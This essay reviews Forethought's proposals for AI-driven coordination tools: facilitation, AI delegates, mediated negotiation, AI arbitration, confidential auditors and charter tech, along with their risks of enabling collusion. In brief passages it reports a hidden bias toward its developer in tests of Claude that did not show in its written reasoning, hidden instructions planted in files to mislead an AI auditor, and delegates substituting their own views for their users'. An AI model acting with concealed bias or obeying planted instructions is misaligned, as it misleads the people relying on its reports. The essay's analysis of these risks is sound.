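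Most of the time saved comes from holding the interviews in parallel. If each of the 40 households spoke for three minutes at a meeting, everyone would be there for two hours, or 80 hours in total. If each household instead spent ten minutes being interviewed and ten minutes reading, the total would be about 13 hours.

At a meeting, though, residents can challenge a neighbour's false claim, which they can't do if the neighbour makes it privately to the AI. Forethought recognises that users may lie or try to manipulate the model with hidden instructions. It thinks making the process transparent may be enough, so that others can look for abuse.

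### The Habermas Machine

Forethought's main evidence that this is feasible is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 UK adults, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The software then combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants ranked the resulting statements, privately criticised the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

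In 75 further groups, one member acted as the mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism. The AI's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

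Discussion through the AI also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority raises the score of a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

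The AI may not have been essential to this effect. When participants preferred the human mediator's statement, their views converged to a similar extent, which suggests that the procedure itself caused much of the convergence. The AI's clearer advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system ignored minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36%. Even so, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in only 20–26%.

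Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. Over three weekly sessions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so the machine could have helped people agree on a mistaken view.

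The system can also introduce new ideas. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement made a proposal that none of the participants had suggested, that the government should encourage turnout without coercion. A good human mediator might do the same, but if millions of people used one model, the compromises it tends to propose could appear in many decisions.

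Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that disagreement and emotion help people understand each other's values, and that mutual respect requires them to deal with each other directly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the original study, defines common ground more modestly, as propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. On this view, a statement that clarifies what a group disagrees about is also useful, since the group can then vote or bargain over it. That seems a better aim for the 40 households, who need a decision about the boiler more than a shared opinion.

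People may not want AI to facilitate deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part when AI was the facilitator, though they weren't shown what such a system produces. Trust can also be a problem. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the Habermas Machine partly because they misunderstood how much its results depend on design choices, such as the ranking method.

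### Later trials of AI facilitators

The Habermas Machine collects written opinions from people who never talk to each other. Two 2026 studies instead put AI facilitators into live text chats between three people, with different results.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people discuss how to divide real donations among charities. Their AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. The facilitators were only supposed to help people talk, but they also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points.

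*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI facilitator helped groups reach the right decision more often. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and they had to combine it to identify the best candidate. The AI didn't know the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be settling too early. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the AI (32.6%) and in 52 of 92 groups with it (56.5%).

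The hiring task had a correct answer, whereas the charity task depended on what people valued. An AI facilitator may therefore help more when people haven't shared what they know than when they want different things. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if it was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous, which may also explain part of the gain. When the AI messaged members individually, groups did as well as when it addressed everyone, but they did not share significantly more private information about the best candidate than groups without AI.

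Neither study included a human facilitator. That is reasonable for short chats, which rarely have one, but it means the studies don't show whether AI should replace facilitators in groups that already use them. In both settings, builders should test whether a facilitator changes what groups decide, as well as whether people like it.

### Speaking for an absent person

Several of the tools would rely on AI delegates, which act on behalf of a person or group. A delegate first has to learn what its user wants, a task called preference elicitation. Forethought suggests the delegate could interview the user or, with permission, study their emails, browsing history and social media posts. It could then join a discussion or negotiation while the user did something else.

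*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates debate on their users' behalf. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps a written record of their views and joins debates on its own initiative. It can also propose a group statement and rank those that other delegates propose.

Delegates that wrote from memory tended to sound alike. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, opinions in the same debate averaged 0.745 when delegates wrote them from memory, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The similarity suggests that delegates fill gaps in what they know about their users with the model's own views, but it doesn't prove that a delegate has misrepresented anyone, and the interview figure comes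 from only 33 opinions.

Users could correct anything their delegate had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the statement most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Letting users make corrections afterwards therefore protects them only weakly. A delegate should ask its user about a topic before speaking on it, and get approval before committing the user to anything.

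The group statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how concrete they were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the website's method averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But a statement that names who must do what by when gives people more to object to, and one judge rated the single model's statements as much less representative of the delegates' views.

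### Why a neutral mediator can't find every deal

In automated negotiation, each party would tell its own delegate what it wants. The delegates would bargain through a neutral AI mediator, which could receive confidential information from both sides without passing it on. The delegates would consult their users if something important was unclear, then return with a proposal and an explanation of why it would be hard to get more.

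Forethought notes that misleading the mediator will sometimes be worthwhile because of "impossibility theorems". It doesn't name them, but the best-known one for bargaining is the one the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. In the standard example, a seller and a buyer each value an item at between £0 and £1,000. All amounts are equally likely, and each person knows only their own. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the item more, their average combined gain would be about £167, counting cases without a trade as zero.

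The difficulty is getting honest answers. The mediator could ask both people for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, set the price halfway between them. A buyer who values the item at £600 and faces an honest seller would then gain £90 on average by telling the truth. By claiming to value it at £400, the buyer would miss some deals but pay less in the others, and would gain £120 on average. The seller has the same reason to overstate their value. If each adjusts for the other's dishonesty, a seller who values the item at £400 may ask for £517 while the buyer offers £483, so they miss a deal worth £200.

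Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if the two ranges of values overlap, both people are free to walk away, and no outsider adds money. Buyers have reason to be honest only if their expected profit rises with their value at a rate equal to their chance of trading. If both people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every worthwhile trade goes ahead, a buyer with value *v* has a chance *v* of trading, and so needs an expected profit of at least *v*²/2. That averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6, for a total of 1/3, but the trades are worth only 1/6 on average.

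Under the best possible procedure, the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If *d* is the difference between the values, the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1. This equals 9/64, or £141, which is 84% of the full £167. About 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

Confidentiality alone doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem applies even when both sides trust the mediator completely. The mediator also has to stick to its rule, so after hearing honest answers of £400 and £600, it must not propose £500, even though both people would accept. Forethought wants the mediator to search for deals that all parties will like, but if it always proposed such deals, people would have a reason to lie. Forethought hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps much or people can't tell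 when it would.

A mediator could still improve on ordinary haggling, where bluffing and delay may lose more value than the theorem requires. It could also inspect evidence. If the seller's accounts showed that the item was worth at most £300 to them, and the buyer's showed that it was worth at least £700, a fixed price of £500 would benefit both, whatever their exact valuations. Negotiating over many issues can also limit exaggeration, because nobody can plausibly claim that every issue is their top priority.

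One reader worried that people with honest delegates would lose out to people who bargain for themselves and lie. One author replied that an honest delegate could still withhold information and could build a reputation for trustworthiness more easily than one person could. Relying on reputation seems likely to work in markets where the same delegates meet often, but less likely to work in a one-off negotiation between governments.

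### AI agents that bargain for people

In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An adviser suggested offers, a coach commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate traded for them. Players could ignore the AI on any turn. The adviser was the favourite of 44% of players and the delegate of only 19%, but only the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. Players often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, which made their offers worse. The delegates' offers also raised gains by 21.6% for players who weren't using AI.

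This supports Forethought's hope that delegates can find deals people miss. But the experimenters set each chip's value for each player, so the delegates didn't have to discover their users' preferences.

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a more realistic market that Anthropic ran with 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without further instructions and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. Users were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

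Anthropic also ran parallel markets to test whether stronger models get better terms. In two of them, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

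People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from the company that sells both models, so the gap may be a different size elsewhere. But if the gap is real, wealthy parties could buy an advantage that others can't see. A negotiation platform could reduce this risk by giving both sides the same model.

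Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices. Users may have more influence in other settings, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment in which results still varied substantially with the person using the agent.

An agent can also be too agreeable. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while humans made concessions out of a sense of fairness. An opponent who knew this could routinely make low offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* warns that firms may use agents to deal with thousands of suppliers they could never negotiate with individually, so any systematic error would be repeated across all those contracts. It recommends judging an agent by how well it serves its user's interests,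 with the results that theory predicts for skilled bargainers as the benchmark, rather than by how closely it resembles a human.

### Settling disputes cheaply

Forethought's "arbitrarily easy arbitration" would put an AI adjudicator into contracts and online marketplaces to make agreements affordable to enforce. If a client owes a designer £800 and arbitration costs £1,500, the designer probably won't pursue the claim, and the client knows it. The designer may therefore turn down work from strangers.

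1. Before anyone signs, the software extracts the main terms and asks both sides to confirm its interpretation. It might ask what counts as a "finished" design.
2. If a dispute arises, it gathers messages and payment records from connected services. Each side can give an interview and submit more evidence.
3. It considers the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's own position. Where they conflict, it simulates a debate, and then it decides what is fairest.
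4. It explains the decision, citing precedents and, where useful, what would have changed the result.
5. If the parties have put money in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until the dispute is over, the software can release it automatically.
6. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger one to involve a human. The courts remain the last resort.

The third stage may be less predictable than businesses want. Someone who has negotiated a strict deadline won't want the adjudicator to excuse a late delivery because that seems fairer. Contracts could state whether the software should apply the exact wording or a broader standard of fairness.

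False evidence is another difficulty. Forethought proposes a small penalty when evidence is very likely to be fraudulent. But if a forged message raises someone's chance of winning £800 by 20 percentage points, it is worth £160 to them. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed £800 for forgery to lose money on average. Forethought acknowledges that current systems can't properly handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, so it recommends starting with disputes that take place entirely online.

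An AI adjudicator could be neutral in each case and still favour large companies. A marketplace with 10,000 disputes a year could learn which contract terms and arguments the adjudicator tends to accept, while most of its customers would have only one dispute. Public records of past decisions would help customers' lawyers or AI assistants learn this too.

Forethought also suggests testing an AI adjudicator alongside ordinary arbitration, without letting the AI affect the outcome. A second human arbitrator should decide a sample of the same cases. If the two humans agreed in only 80% of those cases, an AI that agreed with the first human 80% of the time might be as consistent as a person.

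The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025, but only for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the award.

The human role makes the award easier to enforce. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts normally confirm an award unless they find a serious defect, such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers. The New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, requires courts to enforce most foreign awards, but they can refuse if an award conflicts with their country's public policy. Neither text mentions AI. French law on domestic arbitration allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, so a decision made by software alone could be challenged there.

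Courts also rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. That helps make arbitration quick, but it means many of an AI's mistakes would stand unless the contract provided for an appeal. Escrow avoids the need for a court order to pay the winner, but the loser might then have to sue to recover the money.

### Finding people to make deals with

These tools are all for parties who have already found each other. Background networking would look for people who could trade or work together but have never met. Users could type in a wish, such as finding a partner to open a bakery, or let an AI system infer their wishes from their emails, social media posts and chatbot conversations. The system would keep a private "wish profile" for each user and interview them about whatever was least clear.

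A searchable registry would then hold everyone's wants and offers. Delegates would search it for matches, revealing only enough to show whether an introduction was worthwhile, and notify their users of the best ones. A group of 10,000 people has about 50 million possible pairs, so assessing every pair with a language model at one cent each would cost $500,000. If a cheap search first picked 20 candidates per person, the model would assess at most 200,000 pairs, for no more than $2,000.

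Forethought thinks such tools are already technically feasible, but sees no easy answer on privacy. Companies and governments can use widely visible profiles for surveillance, and others can use them for harassment, but hiding the profiles from everyone lets criminals find accomplices unnoticed. Forethought suggests a filter that controls who sees which information, but any filter that blocks criminal matches has to examine what people want.

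Revealing a wish only when two people match wouldn't fully protect them either. An employer could invent a rival company, offer jobs through the registry and see which employees responded. Identity checks and limits on the number of searches would make this harder, but a large employer might still find it worthwhile. A registry limited to one community could ask only for wishes relevant to that community, and wouldn't need to read anyone's private messages.

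People may also be unwilling to pay to find a group that doesn't exist yet. Forethought mentions the "dominant assurance contract" as a possible solution. An organiser might ask 50 people to pledge £20 each towards a shared workshop and promise everyone who pledges a refund plus £2 if too few others join. Someone who wants the workshop then gains from pledging whether or not the plan succeeds. The organiser would lose up to £98 if it failed, so they would need good reason to think that 50 such people existed, which the registry could provide.

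## April 2026: oversight, verification and the risk of collusion

If two AI companies agree to spend six months on safety tests, each needs to know that the other is keeping to the agreement, but neither will want to show a rival its files. Forethought proposes software that would examine confidential data and reveal only the answer to an agreed question. It calls this "structured transparency", following the researcher Eric Drexler. One version would let citizens check on public institutions, and another would let the parties to a deal check on each other. A third idea, "charter tech", would predict how an organisation's rules will work in practice and how people might abuse them.

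The same tools could help people conspire, because a cartel also needs its members to keep their word. Forethought is most worried about the confidential tools.

### Checking public claims against internal records

Forethought's example for public oversight is the British Post Office scandal. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because a computer system called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew of faults in the system and could change branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and that nobody could make such changes.

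Under the proposal, institutions would regularly copy their operational data into a "sandbox", a sealed computing environment. An oversight body would control the sandbox, but no person could read its full contents.

1. The software indexes the institution's press releases, budgets and regulatory filings.
2. It compares them with the internal records, looking for mismatches and for decisions that broke normal procedure.
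3. It investigates possible problems further and passes on those that seem serious and likely enough.
4. It releases its findings without the underlying data. The public might see summaries as they appear.

In a simpler version, an existing watchdog would use similar software on data it already has the right to see, and people would review the most important findings.

Such software might have detected that the Post Office's public statements conflicted with Fujitsu's fault reports. But the branch accounts showed money missing, so a check against those alone would have supported the prosecutions. And because the fault reports came from a supplier, a law that covered only the institution's own records could have missed them.

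### What a small error rate costs

Forethought thinks today's AI can do the basic comparison fairly reliably, but may produce too many false alarms across very large amounts of data. Suppose a department deposits a million records, of which 200 contain a real problem. The software finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each flag takes an official half an hour to review, which costs £30.

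| | Flags | Real problems among them | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% false alarms | 5,179 | 180 (3.5%) | £155,000 |
| 0.1% false alarms | 1,180 | 180 (15%) | £35,000 |
| 0.5% false alarms, then a second automated check | 671 | 171 (25%) | £20,000 |

The second check in the last row dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real problems. It would perform worse if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first check.

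A large department could afford even £155,000 as a one-off cost. But if a million new records arrived every month, the reviews would need about 18 full-time staff. Publishing the software's flags before review would also mean wrongly accusing thousands of officials. Forethought recognises the risk of defamation and suggests a right of rebuttal, so that people could give the system further data in their defence. It seems safer to complete the reviews and hear any rebuttals before publishing anything that identifies a person.

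An opponent could also use accurate findings unfairly. The 180 real problems amount to 0.018% of the department's records, which may be normal, but a hostile politician could present them as evidence of chaos. Publishing the rates for similar departments too would make this harder.

An institution that wants to deceive the public could falsify what it deposits, perhaps with AI's help. Giving watchdogs continuous access to data may also require new laws, which the institutions may resist. Forethought therefore suggests starting with historical internal documents that are now public, such as the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Another project would help an American agency's inspector general, who can already see the agency's files, judge whether the agency had good reason to withhold documents from the public. In both projects, people could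 check the software's findings against the documents before anyone relied on it.

### An auditor for private agreements

For confidential monitoring, companies A and B would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. For the safety agreement, they might ask whether A has trained a model above a certain size since March. The auditor would form hypotheses, search A's data for evidence on each, and ask for anything important that seemed missing. It would then report its conclusions to both companies, including how good its access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. Finally, it would delete A's data.

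A clean report should reassure B more if the auditor catches cheating more often. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and the auditor wrongly accuses an honest company 1% of the time. If the auditor catches 80% of cheats, a clean report lowers the probability to about 2%. If A knows how to hide the evidence and the auditor catches only 20%, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%. A clean report from an auditor tested mainly on honest mistakes may therefore be weak evidence that A isn't deliberately cheating.

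B has to trust the auditor's judgement. The tests of Claude described earlier found a bias towards its developer that mostly didn't appear in its written reasoning, so neither AI company should supply the auditor. A could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files. The two companies could use several models from different developers, but these might still share weaknesses. A reader made a similar point about negotiation in the comments on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, the LessWrong version of the April set, arguing that if every system relied on Claude, any kind of conflict it handled badly would cause trouble everywhere.

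A has to trust the auditor to reveal only what A and B agreed. Even short answers can reveal a lot if B can keep asking questions. If A owns fewer than 16,384 chips, B could learn the exact number with 14 yes-or-no questions by halving the remaining range each time. The parties should therefore fix the list of questions before the audit begins, and perhaps let A veto later additions.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the auditor has seen everything. A could create a convincing set of false records and keep the real work on other computers. When a reader raised the problem of how easily AI can generate evidence, a co-author replied that this was why he considered the tool the most technically challenging in the set. The auditor might eventually need internet access and robots with cameras so that it could explore. He thought faking a whole world that stayed consistent under such exploration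 would be vastly harder than faking a set of documents.

A simple check would compare records from different sources. If A reports 10,000 chips that use about a kilowatt each, or about 10 megawatts in total, but the electricity supplier's bills show 25 megawatts, A has to explain the difference. The reader objected that many agreements concern intentions and interpretations, which cameras can't record. The author mostly agreed, and said the main aim was to widen the range of things people can make agreements about. "No training run above this size" is easier to monitor than "no reckless development", so negotiators could choose terms that an auditor can check.

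Forethought suggests building a prototype that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit. Forethought guesses, with low confidence, that early uses might include checking that a company in a lawsuit withheld only legally protected documents, and proving financial health to investors without showing them detailed accounts. These seem like sensible places to start, because courts and regulators can already punish people who falsify such records.

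### The hardware and the wider state of verification

Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust whoever operates the auditor. Chips with this feature keep data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. They also issue an "attestation", a signed statement identifying the code they are running. Both companies could compare this with the code they approved. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have the feature, and by late 2025 Apple, Meta and Google had all announced services that process people's AI requests in similarly protected environments.

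These protections were not strong enough for a dispute between powerful rivals. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge attestations and get around the protection on Nvidia's chips too. The attack requires physical access to the server, which A would have if the auditor ran in its building.

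The companies could instead use a computer that both had inspected, in a room that both could watch, and destroy it afterwards. Forethought suggests investigating whether anyone can prove exactly what code such a computer is running. A proof would still depend on trusting the chip's manufacturer. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A government that suspected Nvidia or TSMC of hiding a back door would have few other suppliers to choose from.

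Tools for checking compliance with agreements about AI development were at an early stage in 2025 and 2026, and some of the most practical work was on locating chips. Lucid Computing develops technology to track the location of export-controlled AI chips. One method is to send a chip a message and time the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. By December 2025, Nvidia had also built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

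But a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Proposals for wider agreements add monitoring devices attached to the chips, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. In 2025, much of the necessary equipment was still unbuilt or untested against determined cheats. An accurate count of chips may matter most. In October 2026, Forethought published an argument that America's real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in AI computing power, rather than being a few months ahead. If so, a large hidden stock of chips would undermine an agreement more than a small unreported experiment would.

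### Predicting how people will abuse the rules

Charter tech deals with documents that set the rules for later decisions, such as constitutions, company charters and treaties. Forethought describes a "governance dynamics analyser" that would turn a document into a map of who holds which role, what each person can decide and who can appeal. It would ask about anything ambiguous, then compare the map with a library of known failures, such as a chair who controls the agenda. It could also simulate people trying to exploit the rules and propose safer versions that preserve what the drafters intended.

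Suppose a charity has nine trustees. Five must attend for a meeting to count, a majority of those present can dismiss any trustee, and the remaining trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. Three allies and two other trustees attend a meeting. The allies win a 3–2 vote to dismiss the four absent trustees, then another 3–2 vote to replace them with friends. The allies and their friends now hold seven of the nine seats, and no rule has been broken.

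The analyser could suggest that dismissals need six votes out of nine, whoever attends. But any four trustees could then protect a corrupt colleague. Whether that is a worse danger depends on the people involved, so no one can tell from the charter alone. To test the analyser's predictions, Forethought suggests working with groups that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects and online organisations whose members vote on a blockchain.

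The three allies could run the same analysis to find out which meeting to attend. Forethought acknowledges that charter tech could aid corporate takeovers and coups, but thinks wide access would make it beneficial on balance. That argument works well for a charity that can amend its charter within a month, but less well for a national constitution, since legislators may need years to close a gap that a faction can exploit in a day.

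### Moving together

Before the April set appeared, a reader of Forethought's overview asked for tools to create common knowledge of better equilibria and coordinate moves to them. Charter tech provides only part of this. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The reader's examples included AI companies that would stop racing if others did, and people who would leave a toxic social network if everyone else left too. One of the authors replied that this belonged under coordination tech, called it a thorny area, and pointed to the forthcoming discussion of charter tech.

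Charter tech could show that a better arrangement would be stable, but people also need a way to move to it together. For example, software could collect conditional promises. Suppose two of five AI companies will pause if at least three do, one will pause if at least four do, and two will pause only if all five do. No company will go first, but software with access to all five promises could announce a joint pause that satisfies everyone. If one of the two companies that require all five refused, the other would drop out, followed by the company that needs four, and then the last two. Each company would also need confidence that the others had paused, which confidential monitoring could help provide.

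The software would work just as well if the five companies were promising to raise their prices.

### How the tools could help cartels and plotters

Cartels often collapse because members cheat. Suppose two firms each earn £5 million a month when both keep prices high, and £2 million when they compete. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns £8 million a month until the other finds out and competition returns. Over two years, a firm that keeps the bargain earns £120 million. A firm that cheats earns £156 million if it goes unnoticed for 18 months, but only £54 million if a monitor detects the cheating after one month. So a confidential auditor could hold a cartel together as effectively as it could enforce a safety agreement.

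Competition law already faces a milder form of this problem. The law firm Goodwin reports in *Regulators Consider a New Theory on Algorithmic Coordination* (2026) that competitors increasingly feed data into the same pricing algorithms, and that authorities are asking whether this could amount to coordination even if the companies never talk, though enforcement remains limited. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that some algorithmic collusion counts as tacit agreement, which it defines as coordination that falls short of an express agreement but depends on an inefficient mechanism that a remedy could remove. An AI mediator that carried offers between rivals would probably be easier to challenge than a shared pricing tool, provided that investigators could find out what it had done. They might have little evidence if it had deleted the data.

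It can also be hard to tell a cartel from a socially useful agreement. ProMarket describes work by Madhavi Singh on "prosocial cartels", such as advertiser boycotts, that pursue both commercial and social aims. A joint pause by AI companies might prevent an accident and also protect the companies from competition. An auditor could confirm that they had paused, but not whether the pause was in the public interest.

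Plotters have a different problem, because each person they approach may report them. If they need to sound out 20 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting them, the plot has about a 36% chance of staying secret. If a confidential matching service cut the risk to 0.5% per person, that chance would rise to about 90%. Forethought notes that tyrants have tried to limit people's ability to form networks for much the same reason, so the service could also help citizens organise against a dictator.

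Rose Hadshar, a co-author, had already written about this danger. Her Forethought page lists a 2025 paper she co-wrote on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she also described a less visible route, in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a few oligarchs decide policy behind the scenes.

Forethought adds that automated coordination could weaken ordinary social pressure to behave well. Someone known for treating people badly may struggle to find business partners. If escrow and monitoring made it safe to deal with anyone, a bad reputation would deter fewer of them.

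### How far the authors' replies go

Forethought's first reply is that the benefits are very large. It thinks coordination tech may be close to necessary for developing advanced AI safely, and that society could use it to organise against the abuses. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes another benefit. Better verification could let a country prove that what it is building is only for defence, and others could then accept more defensive building.

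There is good reason to expect open tools to help the public more than cartels, because five firms can already meet in a room to coordinate, while ten million customers can't. But customers can organise only against a cartel they know about, so this argument is weaker for confidential tools, which could help the firms stay hidden.

The second reply is that others will build these tools anyway, with less care, so it is better for cautious people to start early and influence the design. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, made the related argument to 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an advantage from a technology, military and economic competition presses others to adopt it. But that pressure may favour whichever version gives its users the greatest advantage, so an early, careful design won't necessarily prevail.

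This reply is also weaker for confidential monitoring, which Forethought expects to need charitable or government funding. A funder can't assume that a useful version would have been built anyway, and paying for it could also give the cartel its auditor sooner.

The third reply is that some versions of these tools offer little scope for misuse, such as facilitation that everyone can see and charter tech that everyone can use. The charity example suggests that even charter tech needs some care, but open facilitation seems fairly safe. However, rivals such as the two AI companies need secrecy to make a deal, so the safest tools can't replace the confidential ones.

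"Defense-favoured" is therefore a goal that a given design may not meet. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. It calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and asks for more work on which versions, if any, are robustly good. On Forethought's podcast ten days after the April set appeared, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar discussed whether coordination tech is more likely to enable healthy cooperation or collusion. They also discussed automated arms inspection, which would verify compliance without revealing confidential information.

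As a possible safeguard against collusion, auditing services could publish the questions they are asked while keeping the data secret. Two AI companies could publicly ask whether either had exceeded a limit on training, but two supermarkets fixing the price of milk would expose their agreement by asking whether either had sold below that price. The rule wouldn't stop criminals from running their own auditor, and it wouldn't suit diplomatic agreements that need to stay secret, but it would make a reputable service less useful to a cartel.

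### Who controls the system

A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought the April set understated both the risk of collusion and the power of whoever runs these systems. The reader asked, "Who controls the coordination layer?", meaning the services people use to negotiate and settle agreements. In the reader's view, power gathers with whoever controls those services rather than with the makers of the AI models, much as the owners of financial infrastructure can shape a market.

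A mediator that handled £10 billion of deals a year could move £100 million to favoured clients by shifting each price by just 1%. Hardly anyone would notice a £5 difference on a £500 deal. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice a larger disadvantage.

The reader's distinction between the two kinds of company may not last, because one company could run both the models and the mediators. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. It would help if users could take their records to a rival service and outsiders could test the mediator with matched cases. But people will tend to join the service their trading partners already use, so a dominant operator could be hard to replace even if its bias became public.

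One reader worried that an AI used in negotiations, arbitration and monitoring would gain great influence even if it was misaligned (pursuing the wrong goals) or manipulated (following an attacker's instructions). One author was more concerned about manipulation for now, because he thought an AI would need to be much stronger to scheme effectively. He suggested running older, cheaper models in parallel and investigating any disagreements. This could expose a newer model that behaved oddly, but it would miss an attacker's hidden instruction that deceived both models in the same way.

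## April 2026: whether the tools would make public life more honest

People can strike better deals when they can believe what others say in public. In the December set, Forethought argues that its tools for collective epistemics would help mainly by making lies less worthwhile, rather than by helping individual readers. For example, a minister may not make a false claim if she expects it to damage her reputation.

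Forethought compares honesty with corruption. People treat a bribe as a scandal and investigate it when few officials take bribes, but nobody investigates when most officials do. A society could likewise settle into a "high-honesty equilibrium", in which most public statements are honest and a suspicious one is often worth investigating. It could also settle into a "low-honesty equilibrium", in which lying is unremarkable, so liars face few consequences and many people have a distorted picture of events.

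Forethought gives three reasons why an honest society would be less likely to suffer a catastrophe. Unscrupulous people would find it harder to gain power by manipulating others. Society could more easily see which actions risk disaster and change the incentives behind them. And a healthy information environment would probably help in ways nobody can list yet.

The second reason is strongest when somebody knows about the danger and is hiding it. If an AI company conceals a failed safety test, a norm of honesty could expose the failure. But the company might sincerely believe its system is safe, in which case better forecasts would help more than honesty.

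### Why honesty and lying can both persist

A simple model, which isn't Forethought's, makes the argument more precise. Suppose a lie gains the speaker 10 points, but the speaker loses *c* points if it is exposed, which happens with probability *p*. Lying then benefits the speaker on average if *p* × *c* is less than 10. Suppose also that *c* is 40 where honesty is the norm, because a liar stands out, and 15 where lying is common.

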